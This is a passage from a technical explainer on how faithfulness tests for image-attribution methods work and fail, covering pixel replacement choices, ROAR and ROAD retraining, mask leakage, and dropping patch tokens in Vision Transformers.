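Blücher and colleagues also filled gaps with pieces of other training photos. Each piece was a natural image, but its content contradicted the rest of the picture, and the network's confidence in the original class fell steeply. Confidence fell least when diffusion models filled the gaps, which Blücher and colleagues take as a sign of reliability. Confidence may stay high because the edit did little damage, but the husky example suggests it may also stay high because the diffusion model painted the evidence back in.

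### Why the best explanation method depends on the replacement

Picard and colleagues tested how much these flaws matter when researchers compare explanation methods. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photos and 11 different replacements for the deleted pixels, including single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled image frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement, so a researcher could favour some methods by choosing which one to use.

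They then proved that this can happen even in a linear model. Pixel i contributes wᵢxᵢ to the output, so setting it to zero lowers the output by that amount. The lowest deletion curve therefore comes from removing the pixels with the largest wᵢxᵢ first. Gradient×Input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, ranks pixels in this order. Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients with a black reference image also give this order in a linear model, and all four are equally good.

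In a linear model, adding random noise to a pixel instead changes the output, on average, by the pixel's weight times the average of the noise. The pixel's original value no longer matters, so the best order depends only on the weights. According to Picard and colleagues, this makes gradient saliency and SmoothGrad optimal, since both score a pixel by its weight.

That last step has a sign error. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each pixel by 0.5 on average, and adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. The lowest curve comes from adding noise to the pixels with the smallest weights first, the reverse of saliency's order. Saliency's order would be optimal if the noise lowered the pixels on average.

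A model with three pixels shows the difference. Pixels A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the constant b is zero, so the output for the intact image is 2.9. Each table entry is the sum of the average outputs after one, two and three removals, and lower is better.

| Order of removal | Pixels set to zero | Noise averaging +0.5 added | Noise averaging −0.5 added |
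|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C (Gradient×Input) | 1.6 | 15.2 | 2.2 |
| A, B, C (saliency) | 2.8 | 15.7 | 1.7 |
| C, B, A (smallest weight first) | 3.0 | 13.7 | 3.7 |

Each column has a different best order, although the model and the image are the same. The error therefore changes which method benefits from the noise, but the main conclusion still holds. Picard and colleagues also show that, for each replacement, the same order is best for both deletion and insertion.

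The proof adds noise to the pixels, but the experiments replace the pixels with noise. In the linear model, replacing pixel i with noise between 0 and 1 gives it an average value of 0.5 and lowers the output by an average of wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5). The best removal order is then B, C, A. Integrated Gradients gives this order if its reference image is mid-grey instead of black. In general, if every removed pixel is set to the same value, the best method for a linear model is Integrated Gradients with that value as its reference.

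Blücher and colleagues found a similar advantage in a deep network. They computed Shapley values, which average the effect of revealing a region over many combinations of the other regions. This calculation also requires filling in the hidden regions, and the Shapley values scored best when it filled them in the same way as the test. When the test used simple inpainting, their Symmetric Relevance Gain was 0.47 if the calculation also used inpainting and 0.40 if it used the average colour. Both scores were higher than the 0.35 of layer-wise relevance propagation, so the choice of replacement didn't change which method came first.

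Wang and Wang raise the related objection that saliency measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a pixel, while deletion tests how much the pixel contributes. A poor deletion score may mean only that the two methods measure different things.

### Removing information without leaving the distribution

A good replacement should remove the information in a region and keep the image similar to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured the loss of information by how far the logits fell as the replacement covered more of the image. They measured similarity by the distance between the altered image's activations in the network's second-to-last layer and those of the closest training image. A larger distance means the altered image is more unusual for that network.

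None of the existing replacements both removed information well and kept the image in distribution. The better a replacement removed information, the further it pushed the image out of distribution. This fits how individual replacements fail, since blurring leaves much of the evidence in place and noise turns the photo into something the network never saw in training.

Picard and colleagues also calculated that, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Most of the area under the deletion curve accumulates early, before the probability has fallen far. These results support the argument in *Making Sense of Dependence* for preferring deletion. However, the methods' ranking depends on the differences between their curves, which may be largest in a part of the test that contributes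 little to the total area.

On the ResNet-50, the insertion rankings were much more stable across replacements than the deletion rankings. Picard and colleagues suggest that this stability, which would normally count in favour of insertion, may come from a flaw that the insertion tests share. They argue that because each test begins far outside the distribution, it favours whichever method brings the image back most quickly, and this may be the same method for every replacement.

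They repeated the comparison on a Vision Transformer with 16 by 16 patches, using 9 replacements and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet-50, and insertion depended more on the replacement. They painted over pixels and left all the tokens in place, so switching to a transformer doesn't solve the problem if the experimenter still paints over pixels.

One solution is to design a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that brings the activations in the second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives almost no information. To keep the image fairly natural, the optimiser can rearrange its patterns but must keep the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of the dataset. This image balanced removing information and staying in distribution better than the other replacements did. But every network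 needs its own image, so comparing networks would also mean comparing replacements. Even if the image carries no information as a whole, pasting a small piece of it into a photo could create new artefacts.

### Does Symmetric Relevance Gain solve the problem?

With Symmetric Relevance Gain, Blücher and colleagues tried to fix the score rather than the replacement pixels. They argue that a replacement limits what each removal order can show on its own, and that subtracting the area under one order's curve from the area under the other's removes this limit.

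Suppose the replacement quickly ruins the prediction, so removing regions at random gives a curve with an area of 0.10. Removing a perfect map's highest-ranked regions first can lower the area by at most 0.10, since it can't fall below zero. Removing the lowest-ranked regions first can raise it by up to 0.90, since it can't exceed 1. With a gentler replacement and a random area of 0.80, the limits are 0.80 and 0.20. The two limits always add up to 1, so the maximum combined gain is the same for every replacement.

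To test this, they combined five replacements, four numbers of regions and two ResNet-50 networks into 40 set-ups. On 100 ImageNet photos, these produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods when they replaced the highest-ranked regions first, and 23 when they replaced the lowest-ranked first. Symmetric Relevance Gain reduced the number of rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved only neighbouring methods low in the ranking. It also reduced the variance of layer-wise relevance propagation's score across the set-ups to 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate tests.

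The subtraction also corrects the earlier example with the compact and scattered maps, as long as each map's artefact is equally large in both removal orders. Suppose removing the lowest-ranked pixels causes a drop of 0.10 for the compact map (0.05 from lost evidence and 0.05 from the artefact) and 0.30 for the scattered map (0.10 and 0.20). Subtracting these from the drops for the highest-ranked pixels gives 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 for the compact map and 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for the scattered one, so the better map ranks first. But a map's highest-ranked pixels can be compact while its lowest-ranked pixels are scattered. If the artefact from removing the compact map's lowest-ranked pixels were 0.20 instead of 0.05, the two maps would tie at 0.20.

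Picard and colleagues couldn't reproduce the stability. They calculated Symmetric Relevance Gain for 12 methods on a ResNet-50 with 10 replacements and 14,000 explanations, and found that the rankings changed as much as they did for deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues tested only replacements that remove little information.

That is plausible for inpainting, but the five replacements also included pieces of other photos, which made the network lose the original class quickly. Other differences between the studies may also matter. Twelve methods offer many more chances for two neighbours to swap places than the six methods and random order that Blücher and colleagues ranked. They also averaged each map's scores within regions before the test, which makes scattered maps less scattered. The results are hard to compare directly because one team counted distinct rankings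 and the other plotted how the ranks changed. Symmetric Relevance Gain seems to be an improvement under the conditions Blücher and colleagues tested, but researchers who use it still need to try several replacements.

### Choosing the settings to get the result

If the ranking depends on the settings, a researcher can look for settings that favour a particular method. Wickstrøm and colleagues did this deliberately in a comparison of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), saliency and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They varied three settings within the range of common practice: the number of pixels removed at each step, the replacement (one of two kinds of noise or a blur), and whether to rescale the attribution scores first. This gave 18 combinations for each dataset.

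On MNIST, changing only what replaced the removed pixels changed which explanation method scored best. With uniform noise, saliency came first at 20.23, followed by KernelSHAP at 23.94 and LRP at 25.19, where lower is better. With blurring, LRP moved from last to first at 19.31, ahead of saliency at 22.96 and KernelSHAP at 24.87. Other papers use all of these settings.

On PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, changing the settings could make any of the three methods win. Some margins were small, such as 19.55 for KernelSHAP against 19.95 for saliency (lower is better), but a results table would still put KernelSHAP first. On ImageNet, saliency won with the original settings and in all three attempts to favour a particular method, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank to 74.21 against 74.66. The ImageNet test used only 100 photos and three methods, so it is weak evidence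 that rankings are harder to manipulate on larger photos.

A researcher doesn't have to cheat for this to happen. Someone who tries a few reasonable settings while developing a method and then reports the one that worked best has run the same kind of search. Blücher and colleagues similarly point out that someone could in principle promote any method by picking the right one of their 40 set-ups.

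As a safeguard, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. On a scale where 0 is best, LRP had the best average across all four datasets (0.29), followed by KernelSHAP (0.31) and saliency (0.41). The spread was up to 0.31, so the difference between the first two means little. Saliency also had the worst average on ImageNet, although it won all four comparisons that the paper reports in detail. This conflict is a good reason to publish the individual rankings along with the average.

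Some recent papers test more than one replacement for the removed patches. *MambaLIFT* (2026) repeats its test on 1,000 images with a blur instead of the average colour, using the same attribution maps. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores for a Vision Transformer over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. Both approaches make it harder to get a good result through a lucky choice of replacement, but they don't help with an error that all the replacements share. If scattered maps benefit from an artefact under all three replacements, their average score will benefit too.

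*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical data, declines to treat removal tests as a measure of faithfulness. Its experiment couldn't separate the effect of losing important pixels from the effect of the images being out-of-distribution, and it wasn't clear which replacement values, if any, were neutral.

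## Removing pixels and retraining the classifier

A classifier does badly on photos with greyed-out patches partly because its training photos had none. To correct for this, an experimenter can train a new classifier on photos with the same pixels missing and measure its accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the remaining pixels are enough to recognise the object.

### The ROAR procedure

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test on this idea and named it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

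1. Train a network on the original photos.
2. Compute an attribution map for every photo in both the training set and the test set, and rank each photo's pixels.
3. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every photo with the average colour.
4. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training photos, and measure its accuracy on the altered test photos.
5. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
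6. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

A better map should make accuracy fall faster. Hooker and colleagues compared each explanation method with two controls that don't use the network. One ranks pixels at random. The other, a Sobel filter, ranks them by how sharply the brightness changes around them, so it mostly marks edges.

The experiments used ResNet-50 networks and three photo collections: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They also included the reverse test, keep and retrain, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Testing 18 ways of ranking pixels required 540 altered datasets and, with five networks trained on each, 2,700 training runs.

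### Why retraining answers the distribution objection

A replacement colour is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. In ROAR, the average colour appears throughout the training photos, so the new network can learn to ignore it. The altered test photos also resemble the ones it trained on, which removes the main reason to distrust its output.

Retraining makes a large difference when pixels are removed at random. On intact ImageNet photos, accuracy was 76.68%. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such photos reached 63.53%. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so even a scattered tenth of them gives a fair impression of the scene.

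Hooker and colleagues also tried the test on artificial data where they knew which features mattered. Each example had 16 numbers, and only four carried information about the label. They removed the numbers in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell early, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative numbers, 75% of the total, were gone.

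### Which methods beat random removal

The table gives the average accuracy of the retrained ImageNet networks for some of the rankings. Guided backpropagation is a version of gradient saliency that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are variants of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy gradient maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

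| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient saliency | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 63.25 |
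| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 | 53.38 |

In the first three columns, lower is better. Gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation mostly did worse than random removal on all three collections. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level, but in their results guided backpropagation is slightly ahead of random at 10%. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help either. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were far better than everything else.

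Higher is better in the last column, and the order of the seven rankings is exactly the reverse of their order at 90% removed. VarGrad does best when its top pixels are removed and worst when only those pixels are kept. Most of the methods Hooker and colleagues tried scored within a narrow range on the keep-and-retrain test, so they concluded that it separates methods poorly and gave its results little weight.

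*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) disputes that conclusion. Integrated Gradients gives negative scores to pixels that count against a class, which puts them at the bottom of the ranking. Removing the top pixels leaves these negative ones in the photo, where a new network can still learn from them. Squaring the scores moves the strongly negative pixels to the top. Comparing signed maps with squared ones therefore makes ROAR look better at telling methods apart than it is. The paper found that keep and retrain separates methods well when the settings are consistent.

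The sign can't fully explain the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, though. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic maps without averaging any noisy copies, the maps did only slightly better than random. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the photo.

### A different network, and redundant evidence

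ROAR tests an explanation of one network by measuring the accuracy of another, which is trained after the marked pixels are removed. Suppose an attribution map perfectly marks the snow that the classifier in the earlier example used to recognise wolves. ROAR removes the snow from every training photo, and the new network may learn to use ears and muzzles instead. If it does, its accuracy stays high, and the map gets a bad score even though it explained the original classifier correctly.

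The same thing can happen in a linear model. Suppose the label depends on a signal s, and the model receives three features, x₁ = s + n, x₂ = s + 2n and x₃ = n, where n is noise. A model that outputs x₁ − x₃ gets s. It needs x₃ to cancel the noise, and without it the output is s + n. But a model retrained without x₃ can output 2x₁ − x₂, which is also s, so ROAR would rate x₃ as unimportant.

The artificial data of Hooker and colleagues have this structure, since the same noise runs through all 16 numbers. A model fitted by least squares will generally use the 12 uninformative numbers to cancel some of that noise. The early fall in accuracy without retraining was therefore at least partly due to the model's reliance on them. ROAR correctly identified which numbers carry information about the label, but these are not necessarily the only numbers the model used.

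Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is reasonable, but it only supports maps that do well on the test. When accuracy doesn't fall, the original network may not have used the removed pixels, or the remaining pixels may contain other evidence that the new network can use.

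When evidence is redundant, Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several removal levels and looking for a sharp drop in accuracy where the last copy disappears. As with the deletion score, this doesn't help a map that ranks one copy first and the other last. They also rule out ROAR for simple models that ignore some of their inputs, such as decision stumps, unless the experimenter computes new maps after each retraining.

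The amount of computation is a more practical problem. Researchers must train separate networks for every method at every removal level, so few can repeat the ImageNet experiment. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that ROAR has been applied only at small scale for this reason. It still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because ROAR controls for the shift in distribution.

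### How a bird-shaped hole reveals the bird

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Suppose a network has to tell herons from ducks, and an attribution map marks exactly the pixels of the bird. ROAR paints those pixels grey in every photo, leaving a grey silhouette with either a long neck or a short one. After training on thousands of these photos, the new network can learn to tell the birds apart by outline. Accuracy then stays high, and the map gets a bad score even though it marked the right pixels.

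Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak with information theory. The entropy H(C) measures how uncertain the class C is before anyone sees the photo, and it is 1 bit for two equally likely classes. The mutual information I(X; C) is the amount by which this uncertainty falls once X is known:

I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X)

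The more information an altered photo holds about the class, the higher the accuracy that a retrained network can usually reach. Rong and colleagues split this information into three parts, where x′ is the altered photo and M is the mask, meaning the pattern of removed pixels:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known, and the test is meant to measure only this term. I(C; M) is the information the shape of the mask alone gives about the class. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the information the mask would still add about the class once the altered image is known.

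Suppose the class is whether an object is on the left or the right, both equally likely, and the map removes the whole object from a plain background. The remaining pixels contain no information about the class (0 bits), but the position of the mask reveals it (1 bit). If the hole is grey, the mask is visible in the image, so the mitigator is 0. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so a retrained network can classify every image correctly.

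Now suppose the hole blends in so well that no one can find it. The mask would then add a full bit of information about the class beyond what the photo shows, so the mitigator is 1 and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Accuracy falls to chance, as it should for a map that correctly marks the object.

The leak is large on real photos too. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on masks from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photos in ten classes. The masks showed which pixels were missing but none of the pixel values. With masks from the most revealing explanation method, the network classified almost 80% of the photos correctly, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photos. When the replaced pixels all had the average colour, a second, small network learned to spot them almost perfectly, so the mitigator was close to zero.

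### Noisy linear imputation and ROAD

The remedy follows from the formula. A mask may hold class information as long as the altered photo doesn't reveal the mask. Rong and colleagues therefore fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

pixel = ⅙ × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + ¹⁄₁₂ × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

Noisy linear imputation fills a missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.9, the missing pixel gets 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.7. When neighbouring pixels are missing as well, their equations contain each other's unknown values, so a computer solves them together. The method then adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognising filled pixels by how exactly they match the average.

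Rong and colleagues compared two ways of filling in removed pixels on CIFAR-10, noisy linear imputation and the average colour. They ranked eight explanation methods: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and three noise-based variants of each. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the rankings from different tests.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
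|---|---|---|
| Highest-first and lowest-first removal, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first removal, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest-first removal | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-first removal | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, a method's performance in one removal order did not predict its performance in the other. For example, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of its family when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and the best when the lowest-ranked were removed first. With the new fill, it was the best in both orders.

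The last two rows led Rong and colleagues to drop retraining. They named the new test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, against 3,903 seconds with ROAR. They also trained more than 1,000 networks on Food 101, which has larger photos, and report that the results support those from CIFAR-10. Researchers still use ROAD to check for leakage. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD scores for three ImageNet classifiers alongside the usual deletion and insertion scores.

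Agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is right, since both may share an error, and eight variants of two methods are a narrow sample. The fill may also hide large holes poorly. Rong and colleagues checked how well it hides missing pixels by removing pixels at random, which is the easy case because most missing pixels still have real neighbours. If a whole heron is missing, the same equations produce a smooth patch with no detail, and a network may well recognise the patch's outline.

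### The advantage of blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, offer an explanation for the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad that has little to do with faithfulness. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of bird photos, with two rankings that don't depend on the network. They removed random pixels for one and a single random rectangle of the same total area for the other.

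| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better under ROAR, although it contains no information about what the network used. A large rectangle can remove the whole bird, while scattered holes leave a real pixel next to almost every missing one, so the new network loses little accuracy.

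In the ImageNet experiments of Hooker and colleagues, the random control removed scattered pixels, so a method that marks compact areas could beat it easily, whether or not it marked the right ones. A random rectangle would have been a tougher control. The difference between scattered and compact pixels probably also explains why keep and retrain reversed the order. A tenth of the pixels scattered across a photo thinly samples the whole image, while a compact tenth shows only one small piece of it.

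Retraining reverses the bias in ordinary deletion. Wang and Wang found that without retraining, maps that highlight scattered pixels score well because removing those pixels disturbs many filters. With retraining, the network adapts to this disturbance, and compact maps have the advantage.

To test real attribution maps, Song and colleagues blurred them before ranking the pixels. One filter averaged each score with those around it, and another replaced it with the highest score nearby. They tested each filter on nine kinds of map, three photo datasets and three removal levels, for a total of 81 comparisons per filter. In ROAR, the averaging filter lowered accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 comparisons, and the other filter did so in 74. In ROAD, which hides the mask better, the effect remained, with counts of 78 and 76. Some of the differences were small.

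Song and colleagues argue that these improvements can't reflect better explanations. The filters use only the map, not the network or the photo, so by the data processing inequality they can't add information about the network. They also give an example in which a photo has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. Half of the maps mark the first pixel and half mark the second, depending on the model. A filter that always ranks the first pixel highest erases all information about the model, but it improves the ROAR score because the informative pixel is then removed every time.

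The argument doesn't quite settle the matter for blurred maps, because a filter can make existing information easier to use even though it can't add any. If a map's scores are noisy, averaging neighbouring scores may move the regions that matter closer to the top of the ranking, and the map's better test result would then be partly deserved. This defence doesn't apply to the random rectangles, because they contain no information to begin with.

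Accuracy is also strongly linked to mask smoothness before any blurring. Song and colleagues measured each mask's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring cells, which is low for smooth masks. A linear fit on total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy across methods. They recommend reporting total variation next to ROAR scores. Grad-CAM was an exception to the filtering results, probably because its maps are so coarse that a small filter hardly changes them.

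### Training one network to tolerate missing patches

ROAR makes its training masks from the map being tested, so class information gets into the masks. An experimenter can avoid this by training one network with random masks and using it to test every method.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, do this with the in-domain single-deletion score. They take a trained network and train it a little further on ImageNet, with one random patch set to zero in half of the photos. The other half stay intact so that the network remains used to normal photos. They then divide each test photo into 16 large patches and delete them one at a time, restoring each patch before deleting the next. The score is

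average over all photos of ρ(attribution sum of each patch, drop in the logit when that patch is missing)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation across the 16 patches.

Every test photo is missing one patch, as are half of the training photos, so the test photos match the training data, which gradual deletion can't achieve. The position of the missing patch is unrelated to the class, so I(C; M) is zero and the network can't infer the class from the patch's outline. The score depends only on the order of the patches, so a network doesn't score higher just for being more confident, and scores can be compared across networks.

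The extra training changed the network only slightly. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92% on intact photos, and from 41.94% to 53.97% on photos from which Hesse and colleagues had deleted the patch whose removal hurt accuracy most. The probabilities that the old and new networks gave to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, against 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The new network is therefore similar to the original, but not the same. Jain and colleagues went much further and trained networks with half of the patches missing.

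The ranking of methods depended little on what replaced the deleted patch. Using noise instead of zeros gave a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original ranking, and using a blur gave 0.96. This is a clear improvement on ordinary deletion, where the choice of replacement can change which method ranks first. Some of the stability may come from deleting only one patch, which leaves the photo close to normal. Without the extra training, the ranking still correlated at 0.89 with the full test's, but Grad-CAM and its relatives led it instead of a version of Integrated Gradients.

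Even that version scored only 0.25 on the ResNet-50, while BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, reached 0.80. Hesse and colleagues found that ignoring the sign of the scores made the better maps worse, whereas squaring had helped in ROAR. They suggest that the sign matters more when little of the photo is missing, and that the size of the scores matters more when most of it is missing. When they recomputed the maps after every step of an ordinary deletion test, the signed maps again did best.

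Deleting single patches brings back the redundancy problem, because removing the snow on only one side of the husky changes nothing. The score also, in effect, compares each map with an occlusion map of 16 patches, so an explanation method that deleted the same patches and recorded the same logits would score a perfect 1 by construction. Hesse and colleagues accept that single deletions are an approximation and argue that no simple summary of a network can be the only correct one.

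*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to larger removals. It fine-tunes a network on images with random parts missing, up to a fixed share. The test then removes a random selection of the highest-ranked parts, up to the same share. The amount removed therefore stays within the range used in training, but the layout may differ because the highest-ranked parts often lie close together.

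The F-Fidelity paper includes an especially useful check, which adds increasing amounts of noise to maps from one explanation method to produce a set of maps whose correct order is known in advance. With Grad-CAM maps on small photos from CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the set in almost exactly the wrong order. Its correlation with the correct order was −0.99 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, compared with 0.60 for F-Fidelity. (The paper reports these numbers with the opposite sign.) With SmoothGrad-Squared maps, the correlations were 0.66 for ROAR and 1.00 for F-Fidelity.

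The Grad-CAM result is hard to reconcile with a general preference for blurry maps, because noise should make a smooth map rougher and so lower its ROAR score. Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to leakage and possibly to problems with the retraining. The result suggests that ROAR has several biases, and that the photos and maps determine which one has the largest effect.

### Do different photos rank the methods alike?

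A benchmark is hard to trust if every photo produces a different winner. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to see whether raters agree. Each photo acts as a rater that ranks the explanation methods:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

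Alpha is 1 if all photos give the same ranking, 0.5 if the rankings differ half as much as expected by chance, and 0 if they differ as much as expected by chance.

Gomez and Mouchère trained ResNet-50 networks in eight ways on five datasets, which included birds, cars, aircraft, bowel images and human embryos. They added images with masked or blurred regions to the training data, added adversarial images, changed the loss function to make the network less overconfident, and combined these changes. They then ranked 12 explanation methods with eight removal scores.

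Masked and blurred photos raised alpha by an average of 0.06, and all three changes together raised it by 0.08. Adversarial photos alone lowered it slightly. These effects varied widely. On the car photos, masked photos and the new loss function together raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for one score and lowered it from 0.53 to 0.42 for another. With the same training, RISE ranked first among four perturbation methods by deletion score on more than 80% of the bird photos, up from about 60%. But the network's accuracy on intact bird photos fell from 76.6% to 73.9%.

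Alpha measures how consistent a ranking is across photos, so it can be high even when the ranking is wrong, for example if a test favours compact maps on every photo. Gomez and Mouchère also built their training masks from the network's features, so the masks followed the content of the photos. Their networks could have learned to infer the class from the shape of a hole. Hesse and colleagues rule this out by using random patches.

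## How a Vision Transformer leaves a patch out

Retraining adapts a network to images whose removed patches have been filled in. With a Vision Transformer, an experimenter can instead omit the patches' tokens, because most of the network works on a set of tokens rather than a grid of pixels, and the set can be smaller than usual.

### From photo to tokens

In a 224 by 224 photo, the 196 patches form a grid of 14 rows and 14 columns. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies this list by a learned matrix E, the same one for every patch, to get the patch's embedding, and then adds the learned position vector for the patch's place in the grid:

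token i = (pixel values of patch i) × E + position vector i

The class token starts as the same learned vector for every photo. In the Base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the 197 tokens then go through 12 layers, each with two main steps. First, self-attention updates each token with information from the whole set. Then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately.

Before the first attention step, no token contains information from any other patch, so an experimenter can remove a patch completely at this point. A convolutional network has no such point because even its first filters usually overlap.

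### Why attention accepts a set of any size

The attention formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer for translating text:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

The network multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get three vectors, named the query, the key and the value. Q, K and V are the tables of these vectors, with one row per token, and d is the length of a key. For a single token i, the formula becomes

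output i = [sum over j of exp(sᵢⱼ) × vⱼ] ÷ [sum over j of exp(sᵢⱼ)], where sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d

The attention logit sᵢⱼ is high when token j's key matches token i's query. It is called a logit because it goes into a softmax, as the class logits do. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values, in which tokens with higher attention logits get more weight.

Both sums run over whichever tokens are present, so the formula averages 197 values when there are 197 tokens and only 50 when there are 50. The learned matrices act on one token at a time, so their size depends on the length of a token, not the number of tokens. The same is true of the feed-forward network and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within each token.

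A Vision Transformer can also process more patches than it was first trained on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned one on photos of 512 by 512 pixels, which have 1,024 patches, and had to interpolate new position vectors for them. Dropping tokens needs no interpolation, because every remaining patch already has a position vector from training.

### One attention step in numbers

Suppose a photo has only three patches, and each value is a single number instead of a vector. The class token gives the patches weights of 1, 2 and 1 before the division (these are the exponentials of the attention logits 0, 0.69 and 0). The values are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. If we ignore the class token's attention to itself, its output is

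(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.55

Dropping the second patch removes it from both sums:

(1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.30

If the experimenter paints the second patch black instead, its token stays in the set. Say it now has a weight of 1 and a value of 0:

(1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.20

The black patch adds nothing to the numerator, but its weight still adds to the denominator, which reduces the contribution of the other two patches. The output falls by 0.25 when the patch is absent and by 0.35 when it is black, so the black token accounts for 0.10 of the 0.35. In a real network, a black patch rarely has a value of exactly zero, and its token could shift the output in any direction.

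Dropping a patch removes its contribution but also increases the weights of the remaining patches, which still have to add up to 1. The first and third patches each go from a quarter of the total to half. If the second patch had a value of 0.3, the average of the other two, the output would be 0.30 with or without it. Painting it black would lower the output to 0.20. The redundancy problem therefore remains, because a patch that repeats what the others contain can look unimportant when its token is dropped.

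### Dropping 75 patches

Jain and colleagues drop tokens in three steps:

1. Cut the photo into patches, embed all 196 of them and add the position vectors.
2. Take the tokens of the unwanted patches out of the set.
3. Pass the remaining tokens, including the class token, through all the layers as usual.

In some of their examples they remove 75 patches, which leaves 121 patch tokens and the class token.

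The position vectors have to go in before the tokens come out. Counting row by row, patch 100 is the second patch in row 8. If an experimenter removed 30 of the patches before it and then numbered the rest afresh, it would get position 70, at the right-hand end of row 5. The network would then process a scrambled photo. With the original positions, patch 100 stays in row 8 and there are simply gaps around it. (Whether those gaps give the network information is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

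A deletion test works the same way as with painted pixels, but it ends with only the class token left. The class token starts out the same for every photo, so the final score for a given class is also the same for every photo. Each run takes less computation as patches are removed, because attention compares every token with every token. The full set of 197 tokens has 38,809 pairs, while a set of 122 has 14,884.

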